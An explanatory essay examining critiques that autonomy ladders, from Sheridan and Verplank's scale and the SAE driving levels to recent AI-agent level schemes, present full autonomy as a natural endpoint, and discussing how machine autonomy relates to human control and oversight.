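# Critiques that autonomy ladders present full AI autonomy as the natural endpoint

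## What an autonomy ladder is and what its critics claim

An autonomy ladder is a numbered scheme that ranks machines by how much they do without people. At the lowest level a person usually does everything, and at the highest, which most authors call full autonomy or full automation, people have little or nothing to do. The best-known ladder ranks driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5. Others cover surgical robots, military drones and, more recently, AI agents.

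Critics object less to the sorting than to the direction it suggests. They argue that a scheme that starts with a person in charge and ends with nobody in charge makes removing people look like the way technology naturally develops. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) call the driving levels misleading. They argue that the levels once gave engineers some clarity but now benefit technology developers far more than the public. The critics' objection combines several claims, and some terms are needed to separate them.

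### Agents, capability and permission

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal over several steps. Researchers have no standard definition, and this one covers only what most definitions share. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's description is about freeing the user to do other things, whereas Anthropic's is about what decides the program's next step. Ladders for agents differ in the same way, with some focusing on the user and others on the program.

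Suppose an email assistant can read incoming messages, draft replies and send them from its owner's account, but the owner has told it to ask before sending anything. Its capability is what it is able to do, whether or not it may do it alone. Here, that is writing and sending a decent reply. Its range of action is the set of tools, accounts and environments it can affect, which includes the mailbox but not, for example, the owner's bank account. Its permitted autonomy is how far the owner lets it act without a person, which in this case covers drafting but not sending. Its autonomy is how far it in fact acts without human involvement, which can be less than the owner permits. For example, an assistant that is allowed to send replies may still stop and ask about an awkward message to a client.

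Each of these can change without the others. A better model makes the assistant more capable but gives it no new permission. Connecting the bank account widens its range of action, though the rule about asking can stay in place. If the owner switches that rule off, the same software sends mail by itself, even though it is no more capable than before.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the opposite case. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can affect very little, yet it may work all day in the background unsupervised. They use "agency" for what limited tools restrict, which is close to range of action. But the "AI agency levels" in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) are levels of autonomy by any ordinary reading.

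Feng and colleagues also use a slightly unusual definition of autonomy: the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, where the user may be another AI. This matters for a critique about the removal of people, because an agent that checked every step with a supervising program would count as having low autonomy even though no person took part.

### Four ladders

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) contains the scale that later writers most often treat as the origin of later scales. The report covers the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels divide a task between a human operator and a computer.

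The lower levels of the scale differ in how much of the work the human does. At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the human may or may not perform. At level 5, as with the email assistant that asks first, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it tells the human what it is about to do, in time for the human to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mostly in how much it tells the human. It reports every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at level 9 only if it judges that the human should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

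SAE International, an engineering standards body, applies a similar idea to cars in its driving levels. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, sums up each level in a short phrase, from "you drive, you monitor" at the lower levels to "system drives, you ride" at the top. At Level 3 the system drives, but the human must be available to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within limited service areas, and at Level 5 it needs none on any road, under any conditions. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 widens the operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks and circumstances in which the system works. It doesn't reduce the driver's duties, because the driver already had none while the Level 4 system was running.

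Two ladders from 2025 rank AI agents by different criteria. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues from the AI company Hugging Face, ranks them by how much the model controls the program's flow, the sequence of steps the software runs through. Feng and colleagues rank them by the role left to the user.

| Ladder | What it ranks | Lowest level | Highest level |
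|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, ten levels | Division of a task between human and computer | Human does the whole job up to handing it over for execution | Computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human |
| SAE driving levels, six levels | Division of driving between driver and system; at the last step, operating conditions | Driver does all the driving | System does all the driving, on all roadways and under all conditions |
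| Hugging Face agent levels, five levels | Control of program flow | "Simple processor": the model has no effect on program flow | "Fully autonomous agent": the model creates and runs new code |
| Feng and colleagues, five levels | Role of the user | Operator: user plans and directs, agent helps on request | Observer: user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

A system's level depends a good deal on which ladder is used. Suppose the email assistant works through the inbox by itself and asks its owner only for approval to send. It is at level 5 of ten on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and Feng and colleagues would probably put it at level 4 of five, where the user is an "approver". If the owner stops requiring approval, the assistant moves up Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It probably stays at the same level on the Hugging Face ladder, where the levels depend on whether the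 model chooses functions, controls the next step or writes new code.

Mirsky's ladder adapts the driving levels to artificial agents in general and runs from L0 to L5. An L2 agent handles well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an L3 agent can also decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, places its subjects at L2. They sent email, managed files and ran operating system commands on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. More tools or freedom would not have raised them to L3 without that ability.

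Authors also disagree about what full autonomy, the top of the ladder, means. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts from an older three-level scheme, which allows for an agent that develops its own objectives, and reserves the term for an AI at the third level without responsible human oversight. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, applies "fully autonomous operation" to a system that runs a clinical workflow from checking image quality through to diagnosis, report and follow-up appointment. The system works under minimal oversight, within regulatory guardrails, and passes exceptions to a human. It may well never write new code, in which case it would not be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues'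 definition. Somebody who opposes "full autonomy" in one of these senses may accept it in another.

### The critique in four premises

Teleology is the idea that a process has a built-in end towards which it develops. On this view, an acorn's purpose is to become an oak, and one that never does has fallen short. Putting things in order does not by itself imply such an end. Shirt sizes run from small to extra large, but nobody thinks of a small shirt as an unfinished large one. A pupil in the third year of school, however, is on the way to the fourth, and one who stays in the third has a problem. Critics say people treat autonomy levels like school years when they may be more like shirt sizes.

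Spelled out, the critique has four premises:

1. The levels of an autonomy ladder run in order of how little people do.
2. People read that order as progress and take the top level for the goal.
3. This reading affects what developers build.
4. The top level is not a good goal.

The critics' claims are of quite different kinds. Anyone can check a claim about the order of the levels against the wording of a particular ladder. The levels of driving automation slightly complicate such a claim, because their last step concerns operating conditions.

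The claim that people read the order of the levels as progress needs evidence about how they talk and think. Individual examples are easy to find. The medical survey proposes three levels, and nothing in its definition of the third implies that a hospital should want it. The sense of direction comes from the survey's full title, which includes the word "path" and describes "scaling" agents "from assistance to autonomy". Mirsky similarly writes of what happens once full autonomy "is achieved" and of the time before "reaching this stage". These two examples show that some authors write this way, but not how many do or whether the numbering gave them the idea.

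The premise about developers is harder to establish because it is causal. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, makes a version of it. The report argues that using levels as a development roadmap had drawn attention to machines and away from the combination of human and machine. But a company might equally build whatever its customers will pay for and look up the level number afterwards for its marketing.

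Whether the top level is a good goal depends on values and on facts about risk and benefit, so someone could settle the question without ever seeing a ladder.

None of these premises follows from the ones before it. Feng and colleagues number their levels by "escalating" autonomy without treating the order as progress, and they write in the web version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". A whole industry could read the order as progress while safety law and cost still shaped its products. An enthusiast for full autonomy could agree that ladders steer developers towards it and welcome that. One later premise does require an earlier one, since if nobody read the order as progress, that reading could not influence developers.

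Mitchell and colleagues reject the top level outright, arguing that risks to people grow as users cede control, and they find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents. Yet they also call for widespread adoption of clear distinctions between levels, which they expect to help developers and users understand what a system can do and what risks come with it. The ladder is useful to their case because it lets them specify which kind of agent they think nobody should build.

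The Defense Science Board told the Department of Defense to abandon "levels of autonomy", partly because such schemes imply that a vehicle can run at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a computer may control some functions while a human controls others. The Board also said in its report that the department made too little use of autonomy, giving modest examples such as automated take-off and landing, or automatic return to base when communications fail. It wanted more autonomy, though hardly full autonomy, and saw the value of unmanned systems in extending and complementing human abilities rather than in replacing people directly.

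Mirsky keeps the ladder and also wants more autonomy. Mirsky argues that artificial teammates should have latitude to disobey similar to that of a guide dog, which refuses an order to step forward when it notices a vehicle coming.

The critique can therefore be partly right. To support the claim that ladders present full autonomy as the natural endpoint, critics need to show only that the levels are ordered and that people tend to read that order as progress. Evidence about how people talk is not enough to support the stronger claim that ladders do harm by pushing technology towards that endpoint. Critics would also have to show that ladders influence what engineers build and that full autonomy would be bad.

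Defenders of ladders have two main replies. One is that the levels only describe what systems can do and are not recommendations. The other, which Feng and colleagues develop, is that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has in each deployment, regardless of its capability, so no single level is the endpoint for all systems.

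## Whether more machine autonomy means less human control

It makes sense to rank systems on one line, from full human control to none, only if every gain in machine autonomy reduces human control. Human control here means the power to decide what a machine does and to stop or correct it, which is different from doing the work. Someone who sets a washing machine to 40 degrees and walks away does none of the washing but still decides how the clothes are washed.

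The critique's first premise is only that ladders rank levels by how little people do. Several critics go further and argue that ranking systems on a single scale is a mistake, because a machine can gain a good deal of autonomy without people losing any control. If they are right, ladders describe systems badly. But their argument also makes automation look less threatening than ladders do, since people could stay in charge while machines did more.

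### Two meanings of autonomy

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as with an autonomous region of a country. An email assistant that writes good replies but has to ask before sending them is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness.

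NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, which means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A machine with little ability and little freedom is a burden on its operators. Even one with plenty of both can cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or predict what it will do next.

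The rovers are a counterexample to the assumption behind a single scale, because better software would have made them more self-sufficient without taking any control away from the engineers on Earth. Self-directedness, however, means freedom from outside control, so it can't increase while outside control stays the same. The distinction is therefore an objection to ladders that mix ability with freedom, but not to a ladder that ranks freedom alone. It mostly doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues' ladder of user roles.

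Bradshaw and colleagues make seven further complaints about levels. Most concern what levels leave out, such as teamwork, the context of the task and practical guidance for designers, but a scale can omit these and still put systems in the right order. The most important complaint here is that the levels are not consistently ordered. It isn't always clear whether one action belongs higher or lower than another, and the same machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time.

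Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that full autonomy is barely possible and not always desirable. No machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation, but even a very simple machine looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A typical home thermostat controls the heating well but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Neither Level 5 on the driving scale nor Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy requires competence at everything, so this argument doesn't rule out either. Bradshaw and colleagues also expected even the smartest machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, but general-purpose language models have since weakened that prediction.

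Their case against the desirability of full autonomy has held up better. They argue that automation rarely just removes work, because it also changes the work that remains. A system meant to free up an operator's attention may give the operator more to keep track of. One meant to require less knowledge may require new knowledge, and may leave people without enough context when they do have to decide. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes monitoring as an extra task that comes with automation.

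Bradshaw and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as some factory jobs where minimising human involvement can make sense. NASA also designed one system to run distant spacecraft without people, because signals from Earth would have arrived too late to deal with urgent problems.

### The Defense Science Board's alternative

The Defense Science Board's report on military autonomy directly prompted the 2013 article. After reviewing many studies that the Department of Defense had paid for, the Board called them "counter-productive" and complained that levels of autonomy put the machine ahead of its collaboration with the operator. The Board's verdict and the article's are not independent, because the Board's report cites earlier work by David Woods, one of the article's four authors.

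The Board proposed that, instead of levels, designers examine a system's cognitive echelon, its mission timelines, and the trade-offs between human and machine.

Cognitive echelon concerns whose work the software supports. An operator steers a vehicle and points its sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a commander assesses the whole situation. Each task can go to a person, to software or to both. The Board found that most existing autonomy was at the lowest level, controlling the vehicle. At higher levels, staff often matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

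Mission timelines show how the division of work changes between launch, the main part of a mission and the return. Software might plan the route and handle take-off, hand control to a person when something unexpected happens, and then land the aircraft.

The Board listed five trade-offs that designers tend to make without noticing:

- the best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones
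- efficiency in following a plan against thoroughness in checking that it still fits
- central against distributed decisions
- a local against a global view
- short-term against long-term goals

Its examples come largely from military drones, and they don't fit well with the idea that more automation means fewer people. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. Extra data from the Predator drone led to a 30% increase in the analysts who sorted through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Some of the growth in staff came from commanders asking for more flights, not from automation itself. The Board also thought automation could save labour on the Predator, and suggested that automating take-off and landing could cut its operating costs by 30%.

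This helps explain how the Board could reject levels and still want the military to use more autonomy. It described small drones that needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. It said existing technology could let a single part-time operator run several. The operator would tell the system to search a region for a certain kind of object, and the software would plan the flight paths and send an alert when it found one. That operator does much less than the two soldiers did but still decides what to look for and where.

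A drawback of the Board's framework is that it produces no number, so nobody can use it to say that one drone is more autonomous than another. The Board offered it only as a starting point for the department to refine.

### Automation and control on separate axes

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman blames one-dimensional scales, which he admits his own writing had repeated, for convincing designers that they must choose between automation and human control. He uses two separate axes, one running from low to high automation and the other from low to high human control.

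A phone camera is high on both automation and human control. It adjusts the aperture and focus and compensates for shaky hands, while the user frames the picture, decides when to take it and can touch the screen to change the focus point. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because nobody has time to approve its deployment during a crash. A piano is low on automation and high on control, and its players would not want it automated. A mousetrap is low on both.

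Shneiderman usually prefers designs with high automation and high human control, but he thinks human control can be excessive. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates his scheme, distinguishes over-automation from over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manual did not mention an automatic flight-control system that pilots had no training in switching off. His example of over-control is a car that a drunk driver can start, which a breath-test lock prevents by taking control away from the driver.

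His most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients. He sketches four versions:

| Design | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| A drip delivers a fixed amount | Low | Low |
| A machine sets the dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors | High | Low |
| The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within safety limits | Low | High |
| The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and a hospital centre monitors the devices | High | High |

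The last design is probably the best of the four, but the patient may have less control. The simple trigger lets the patient determine the frequency and total amount of medication, up to a limit, while in the last version software chooses the dose. The patient gets an explanation of the limits, and hospital staff can monitor hundreds of devices at once. Total human control may be as high as before, but some of it has moved from the patient to the hospital. Shneiderman imagines a similar future for cars, with less need for driver control and more supervision from regional centres, a change that drivers could reasonably call a loss.

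It is hard to say who is right about such cases without a way to measure control. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of both axes, but until they exist, a device's position on his chart is a matter of judgement.

The camera example suggests that the trade-off between machine autonomy and human control largely disappears for whole products but remains for single decisions. Either the camera or the user makes the final choice about where to focus, for instance. The camera as a whole can be high on both because it involves many decisions, and the user can take back the ones that matter. Sheridan and Verplank's scale divides up one task at a time, which makes it easier to defend than a ladder that gives a whole product one number.

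### Four dimensions for AI agents

AI agents require more distinctions than the one between automation and control. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that has access to many tools but frequently asks its user for feedback, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' calculator agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. Goal complexity rises from a single simple goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance, and finally to goals that it generates itself. Generality is the breadth of tasks that it can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then rate four systems, including two language models that are now quite old:

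| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score. Both can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, though each still depends on people for some things. Their other scores differ, so the shared autonomy score is a poor guide to how alike the two systems are.

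Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and what kind of environment it works in. AlphaGo scores 1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game in a simulated world. Claude scores 3 because it acts mostly through people, who decide what to do with its output, but can also operate a computer directly. Waymo scores 4 because it moves a real car through traffic, where mistakes may be impossible to undo.

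AlphaGo and Claude differ in goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo pursues a single goal, winning at Go, through a complicated sequence of moves, and it can do nothing else. Claude can coordinate several objectives at once and works across many subjects. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat AlphaGo and Claude alike, and would worry more about AlphaGo than about ChatGPT-3.5, which scores higher on everything else.

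The scores are the authors' judgements, and some depend on how one defines the task. AlphaGo chooses its moves without human oversight but scores only 3 for autonomy, because people have to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. It would presumably score higher if the task were just choosing moves. Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint that autonomy is relative to context applies here too.

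The extra dimensions do not get rid of the ladder either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the SAE driving levels, and it still ends in "full autonomy", where a system can perform all tasks without oversight or control, though they say this is a desirable goal only under strict conditions. Lassiter and Bent reproduce the scale in their compendium alongside another, which runs from AI as a "tool" to AI as an "agent" and also ends in full autonomy. The other three dimensions have top levels too, including unbounded goal complexity and full generality, so anyone inclined to treat the top of a scale as its goal could do so with all four.

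Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also accept the trade-off that Shneiderman wanted to escape. They write that higher autonomy is possible only with less frequent or weaker outside direction or oversight. Their profiles show that autonomy is a poor guide to an agent's other properties, but not that agents can have more autonomy without people giving up some control.

### What a single number is good for

The main argument for keeping a single scale is that regulators have to sort systems somehow, and a number is easy to put into a rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without levels of autonomy, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden the harmless ones or leave dangerous gaps. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

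Canellas and Haga (2020) note in *Unsafe At Any Level* that many US states allowed driving automation up to Level 2 without formal regulation. They also report that SAE presents its levels as a classification that makes communication clearer and imposes no requirements.

Canellas and Haga nevertheless think that the label "Level 2" leaves out the most important thing about that level. The system steers and controls the speed, and the driver does everything else, including watching the road and the system, judging when to switch it off and taking over immediately when something goes wrong. They compare the driver to a team member who never saw the instructions, may have to finish the job without warning and will take all the blame if it fails. The driver does less of the driving than at Level 1 but arguably has a harder job. This is a problem for the critique's first premise as well as for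 SAE, because "how little people do" is not a single quantity either.

It is also unclear how well people understand the numbered levels. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, surveyed consumers about the six driving levels and about an alternative designed for the public. The alternative had mixed results, and with both schemes people were best at telling the extremes apart. That is not much help to drivers at Level 2 or 3, who most need to know what they are still responsible for.

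### Whether levels help designers

A scale that suits regulators may be of little use to the engineers who build the systems. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, debated this in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

David Kaber, an industrial engineer, opened the debate. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he acknowledged several criticisms of levels of automation, including that they don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and may not address the right design question. But he wanted to improve the levels rather than drop them. As an example, he reworked the driving levels, giving the human a larger part at Level 3, particularly in navigation and monitoring. In his 2019 slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design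 methods*, he explains that he wanted to spell out how each division of work would affect a driver's performance, workload and awareness, both normally and when something goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), replied that adding detail would not fix a faulty concept. They report three arguments from Kaber: levels are "handy", designers have nothing better, and SAE's adoption of them is evidence that they are useful. They answer that a model with poor predictive power is not handy, and that the evidence for its predictions comes mostly from laboratory studies with students. They also argue that the lack of a replacement does not justify keeping a model that doesn't work.

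Their best example is several airlines whose policies defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After some experience with these policies, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and no combination is clearly one level above another. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. This is stronger evidence than a theoretical objection, because the airlines had tried using levels and had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

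Jamieson and Skraaning's other example is weaker. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning also point out that the SAE scheme excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. A car can therefore gain a system that takes over the brakes without moving up a level.

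By 2019 the disagreement looked narrower. In his slides, Kaber recommends the original levels mainly for the concept stage, when designers are working out which divisions of work are feasible, and a more detailed version for the next stage. For testing and operation he recommends other methods. He also summarises another contributor, Missy Cummings, as saying that levels are useful for classifying systems but not for designing them. On that view, regulators can still use the levels, but engineers have little reason to make the next level their goal.

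### When nobody reviews the actions

The loss of control is still real. When the owner of an email assistant stops approving messages before they go out, the owner can no longer catch a bad one in time, even if better software makes bad messages rarer.

People sometimes have formal control over a system but cannot exercise it in practice. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that act without traders' oversight. The traders may have the authority to intervene, but the algorithms could destabilise a market before anyone reacts. Shneiderman notes that such market crashes have caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes, though good records often let market managers repair the damage afterwards. People's control therefore depends partly on how fast the system acts and whether they can reverse what it does.

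Users of AI agents are already replacing one kind of control, approving the agent's actions, with another, interrupting it. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as small.

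These users have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is roughly a move from level 5 to level 6 or 7. They still have control, but it now depends on their paying attention, and the longest sessions last more than 40 minutes. Interrupting an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but an email assistant's owner can't take back a message that a client has already read.

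## How an order of levels comes to be read as progress

Autonomy ladders rank systems by how little people do, which doesn't imply that anyone should move up the ranking. The critique's second premise is that people still take the order for progress and the top level for the goal. Critics have argued this most fully about the driving levels, whose top level was added late.

### How Level 5 came about

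In September 2010 a project group at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, drew up a table of degrees of driving automation. The group needed definite cases to work out how German law would treat such systems. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, names five degrees, from "driver only" to "full automation", without numbering them.

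Their example of full automation is modest by later standards. A "motorway pilot" drives on motorways up to a certain speed without the driver having to watch it. Before it reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it brakes to a standstill. "Full" here means that the system does not rely on a human to intervene within those limits.

Stayton and Stilgoe, whose article appeared in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020), describe what happened next. SAE adopted most of the German scheme for its own standard in 2014, but put another level on top. Systems with limits became Level 4, "high automation". The new Level 5, "full automation", was for systems that could drive wherever and whenever a human driver could. The names in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) line up with the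 German ones like this:

| What the system does | BASt's name | SAE's name |
|---|---|---|
| Steers or controls speed | Assisted | Level 1, driver assistance |
| Does both while the driver watches | Partial automation | Level 2, partial driving automation |
| Drives within limits, but may need a person to take over | High automation | Level 3, conditional driving automation |
| Drives within limits and can reach a safe stop by itself | Full automation | Level 4, high driving automation |
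| Drives wherever a typical human driver could | None | Level 5, full driving automation |

The motorway pilot's label therefore changed from "full automation" to "high automation", although its design stayed the same. The German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* still calls Level 4 "full automation" and places "autonomous driving" above it as Level 5.

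SAE International had a sensible reason for separating Level 4 from Level 5. A taxi that works only in the city centre is much less useful to someone who can't drive than a car that goes everywhere, and SAE points out that only Level 5 would meet all of that person's travel needs. Stayton and Stilgoe complain that people then came to treat Level 5 as a "self-evident final goal". They were well placed to notice, having spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving vehicles, but they give no count or source for the claim, and their own article contains a counterexample. In 2018 John Krafcik, then head of the self-driving company Waymo, doubted that anyone would ever reach Level 5 and called it "sort of silly" to think about.

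The hope for a driverless car is also much older than the levels. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015) begins with an empty car lurching down Broadway in August 1925 while a man in the car behind steered it by radio. The following year, newspapers described a similar car as though it drove itself. General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair in New York showed largely automated cars on the expressways of 1960. Stayton attributes the current picture of self-driving cars to a "popular, teleological understanding of technology development". If that is right, the ladder can't have created the idea that cars are on their way to full autonomy, though it may have reinforced it.

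### What invites the reading

Some features of the driving levels make them easy to read as stages. The most obvious is that the numbers go up, as with school years. Stayton and Stilgoe advise against numbering the levels because it implicitly ranks the categories by difficulty and value. SAE International's *Automated driving*, a summary of the 2014 standard, also encourages this reading by offering distinctions for "a step-wise progression through the levels". SAE may only have meant that the categories follow one another without gaps or overlaps, but the phrase can just as easily be read as describing an advance from one stage to the next.

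The names of the levels also make their order look like progress. A car that steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road may be exactly what its buyer wanted, but the name "partial driving automation" makes it sound incomplete next to a car that does more. SAE wasn't the first to use such names, since the German table also had "partial" and "full". The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* replaces "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" with short descriptions. Level 2, for example, is now "driver support for steering AND speed", with continual supervision by the driver. SAE said the change was meant to make the differences between levels easier to understand.

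The way the levels describe people also suggests progress, though less obviously. In the 2021 edition, the driver at Level 1 performs "the remainder" of the driving, or whatever the system does not do. Gasser and colleagues describe the same arrangement the other way round, with the driver either steering or controlling the speed and the system doing the remaining task. If the human's job is defined as whatever the machine can't yet do, every improvement in the machine makes that job smaller, and it is natural to expect the job to disappear. Stayton and Stilgoe similarly object that the levels treat automation as substituting a machine for a driver, which leaves little room for cooperation between them. The 2026 descriptions keep some of this framing, since Levels 4 and 5 both include the words "human driving not needed".

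The unconditional top level probably contributes most to the idea of an endpoint. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 work only under certain conditions. Because Level 5 has no such limits, a Level 4 taxi that serves one city looks like an unfinished Level 5 taxi, even if its passengers never want to leave the city. SAE International acknowledges that the division of work between driver and system is independent of the conditions in which the system operates, but says that the taxonomy "collapses these two axes" into one set of levels for simplicity.

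SAE also had to soften the definition of Level 5 to keep it achievable. A Level 5 car may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, because a human driver couldn't manage one either. It may also stay within the United States for legal or commercial reasons. Stayton and Stilgoe still call the level utopian, because a car that can handle Phoenix would be disabled by the complexity of Rome or New Delhi. They contrast it with the four grades of automation for passenger trains, which are defined for a closed track, so reaching the top grade is not a step toward a train that can run anywhere.

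The driving levels have had all of these features at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The 2026 edition may help a little, because it drops the adjectives but keeps the numbers and the unconditional top level. If people keep describing Level 5 as the goal, the old names were probably not the main cause.

### SAE's claim that the levels have no order

Categories are nominal if they are only labels, like blood groups, and ordinal if they have an order, like first, second and third place in a race. Numbers can be used for either. Bus numbers are only labels, so a number 12 bus doesn't rank above a number 11 or represent a later stage of it.

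SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) added clarifications of "frequently misunderstood concepts". According to Stayton and Stilgoe, one was that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal" and don't represent merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. The 2021 edition keeps this statement and adds that the taxonomy does not imply that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3 or Level 2.

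SAE is right that the levels don't rank merit, but they clearly have an order. From Level 0 to Level 4, the system takes over more and more of the driving, and at Level 5 it does so in more places. SAE International itself refers to the "lower two levels" and the "upper three levels", and explains why one bad road would not get a Level 5 system "demoted" to Level 4. These terms would make no sense for unordered categories such as blood groups. It would be more accurate to say that the levels are ordered by how much the system does, not by quality, as with shirt sizes.

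So the critics can't establish their second premise just by showing that SAE is wrong to call its levels nominal. More direct evidence comes from a web page in which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) introduces the standard. *Defining Automated Driving Systems in SAE J 3016-2021* (2018, evidently updated since) explains the arrival of automated driving with the claim that technology "consistently follows a pattern of upward progression". SAE's warning against ranking the levels is on page 36 of a 41-page technical document, and most people who see a chart of the levels will never read that far.

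### Level 3 as a test of the order

Level 3 is a good test of whether a higher level is also a better or more advanced one. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road, for example in slow motorway traffic, but has to take over "in a timely manner" when the system reaches its limits or something breaks. A Level 4 system can handle the same problem by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

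The handover at Level 3 is difficult because a person who has been free to ignore the road has to understand it again quickly. An unnamed expert confirmed to The Autopian, a car website, that there are no clear rules for when or how the handover should happen, or how long it should take. If the lane markings vanish, the expert said, most systems can use cameras alone to project the lane ahead for about three seconds of safe driving. Other sensors and the car in front might extend this to 30 seconds. Three seconds gives someone who is writing an email little time to take over. SAE International still counts a person who has fallen asleep as the one who is supposed to take over.

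Stayton and Stilgoe report that people in the field commonly describe it as a surprise that Level 3 might be harder to engineer than Level 4. This is modest evidence for the second premise, because it would surprise only someone who expected difficulty to rise with the level number.

Not everyone agrees that Level 3 is harder. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, calls the move to Level 4 "more of a leap than a step", because the car only then handles every driving task independently. A Level 4 system is harder to build than a Level 3 system for the same road, because it has to do everything the Level 3 system does and also cope with its own failures. But the Level 3 system can be harder to keep safe, because it depends on a distracted person.

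A higher level number doesn't reliably indicate better technology, because systems at different levels may work in different places. SAE International notes that Level 4 people movers and airport shuttles have run on enclosed courses for decades. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is considerably more demanding.

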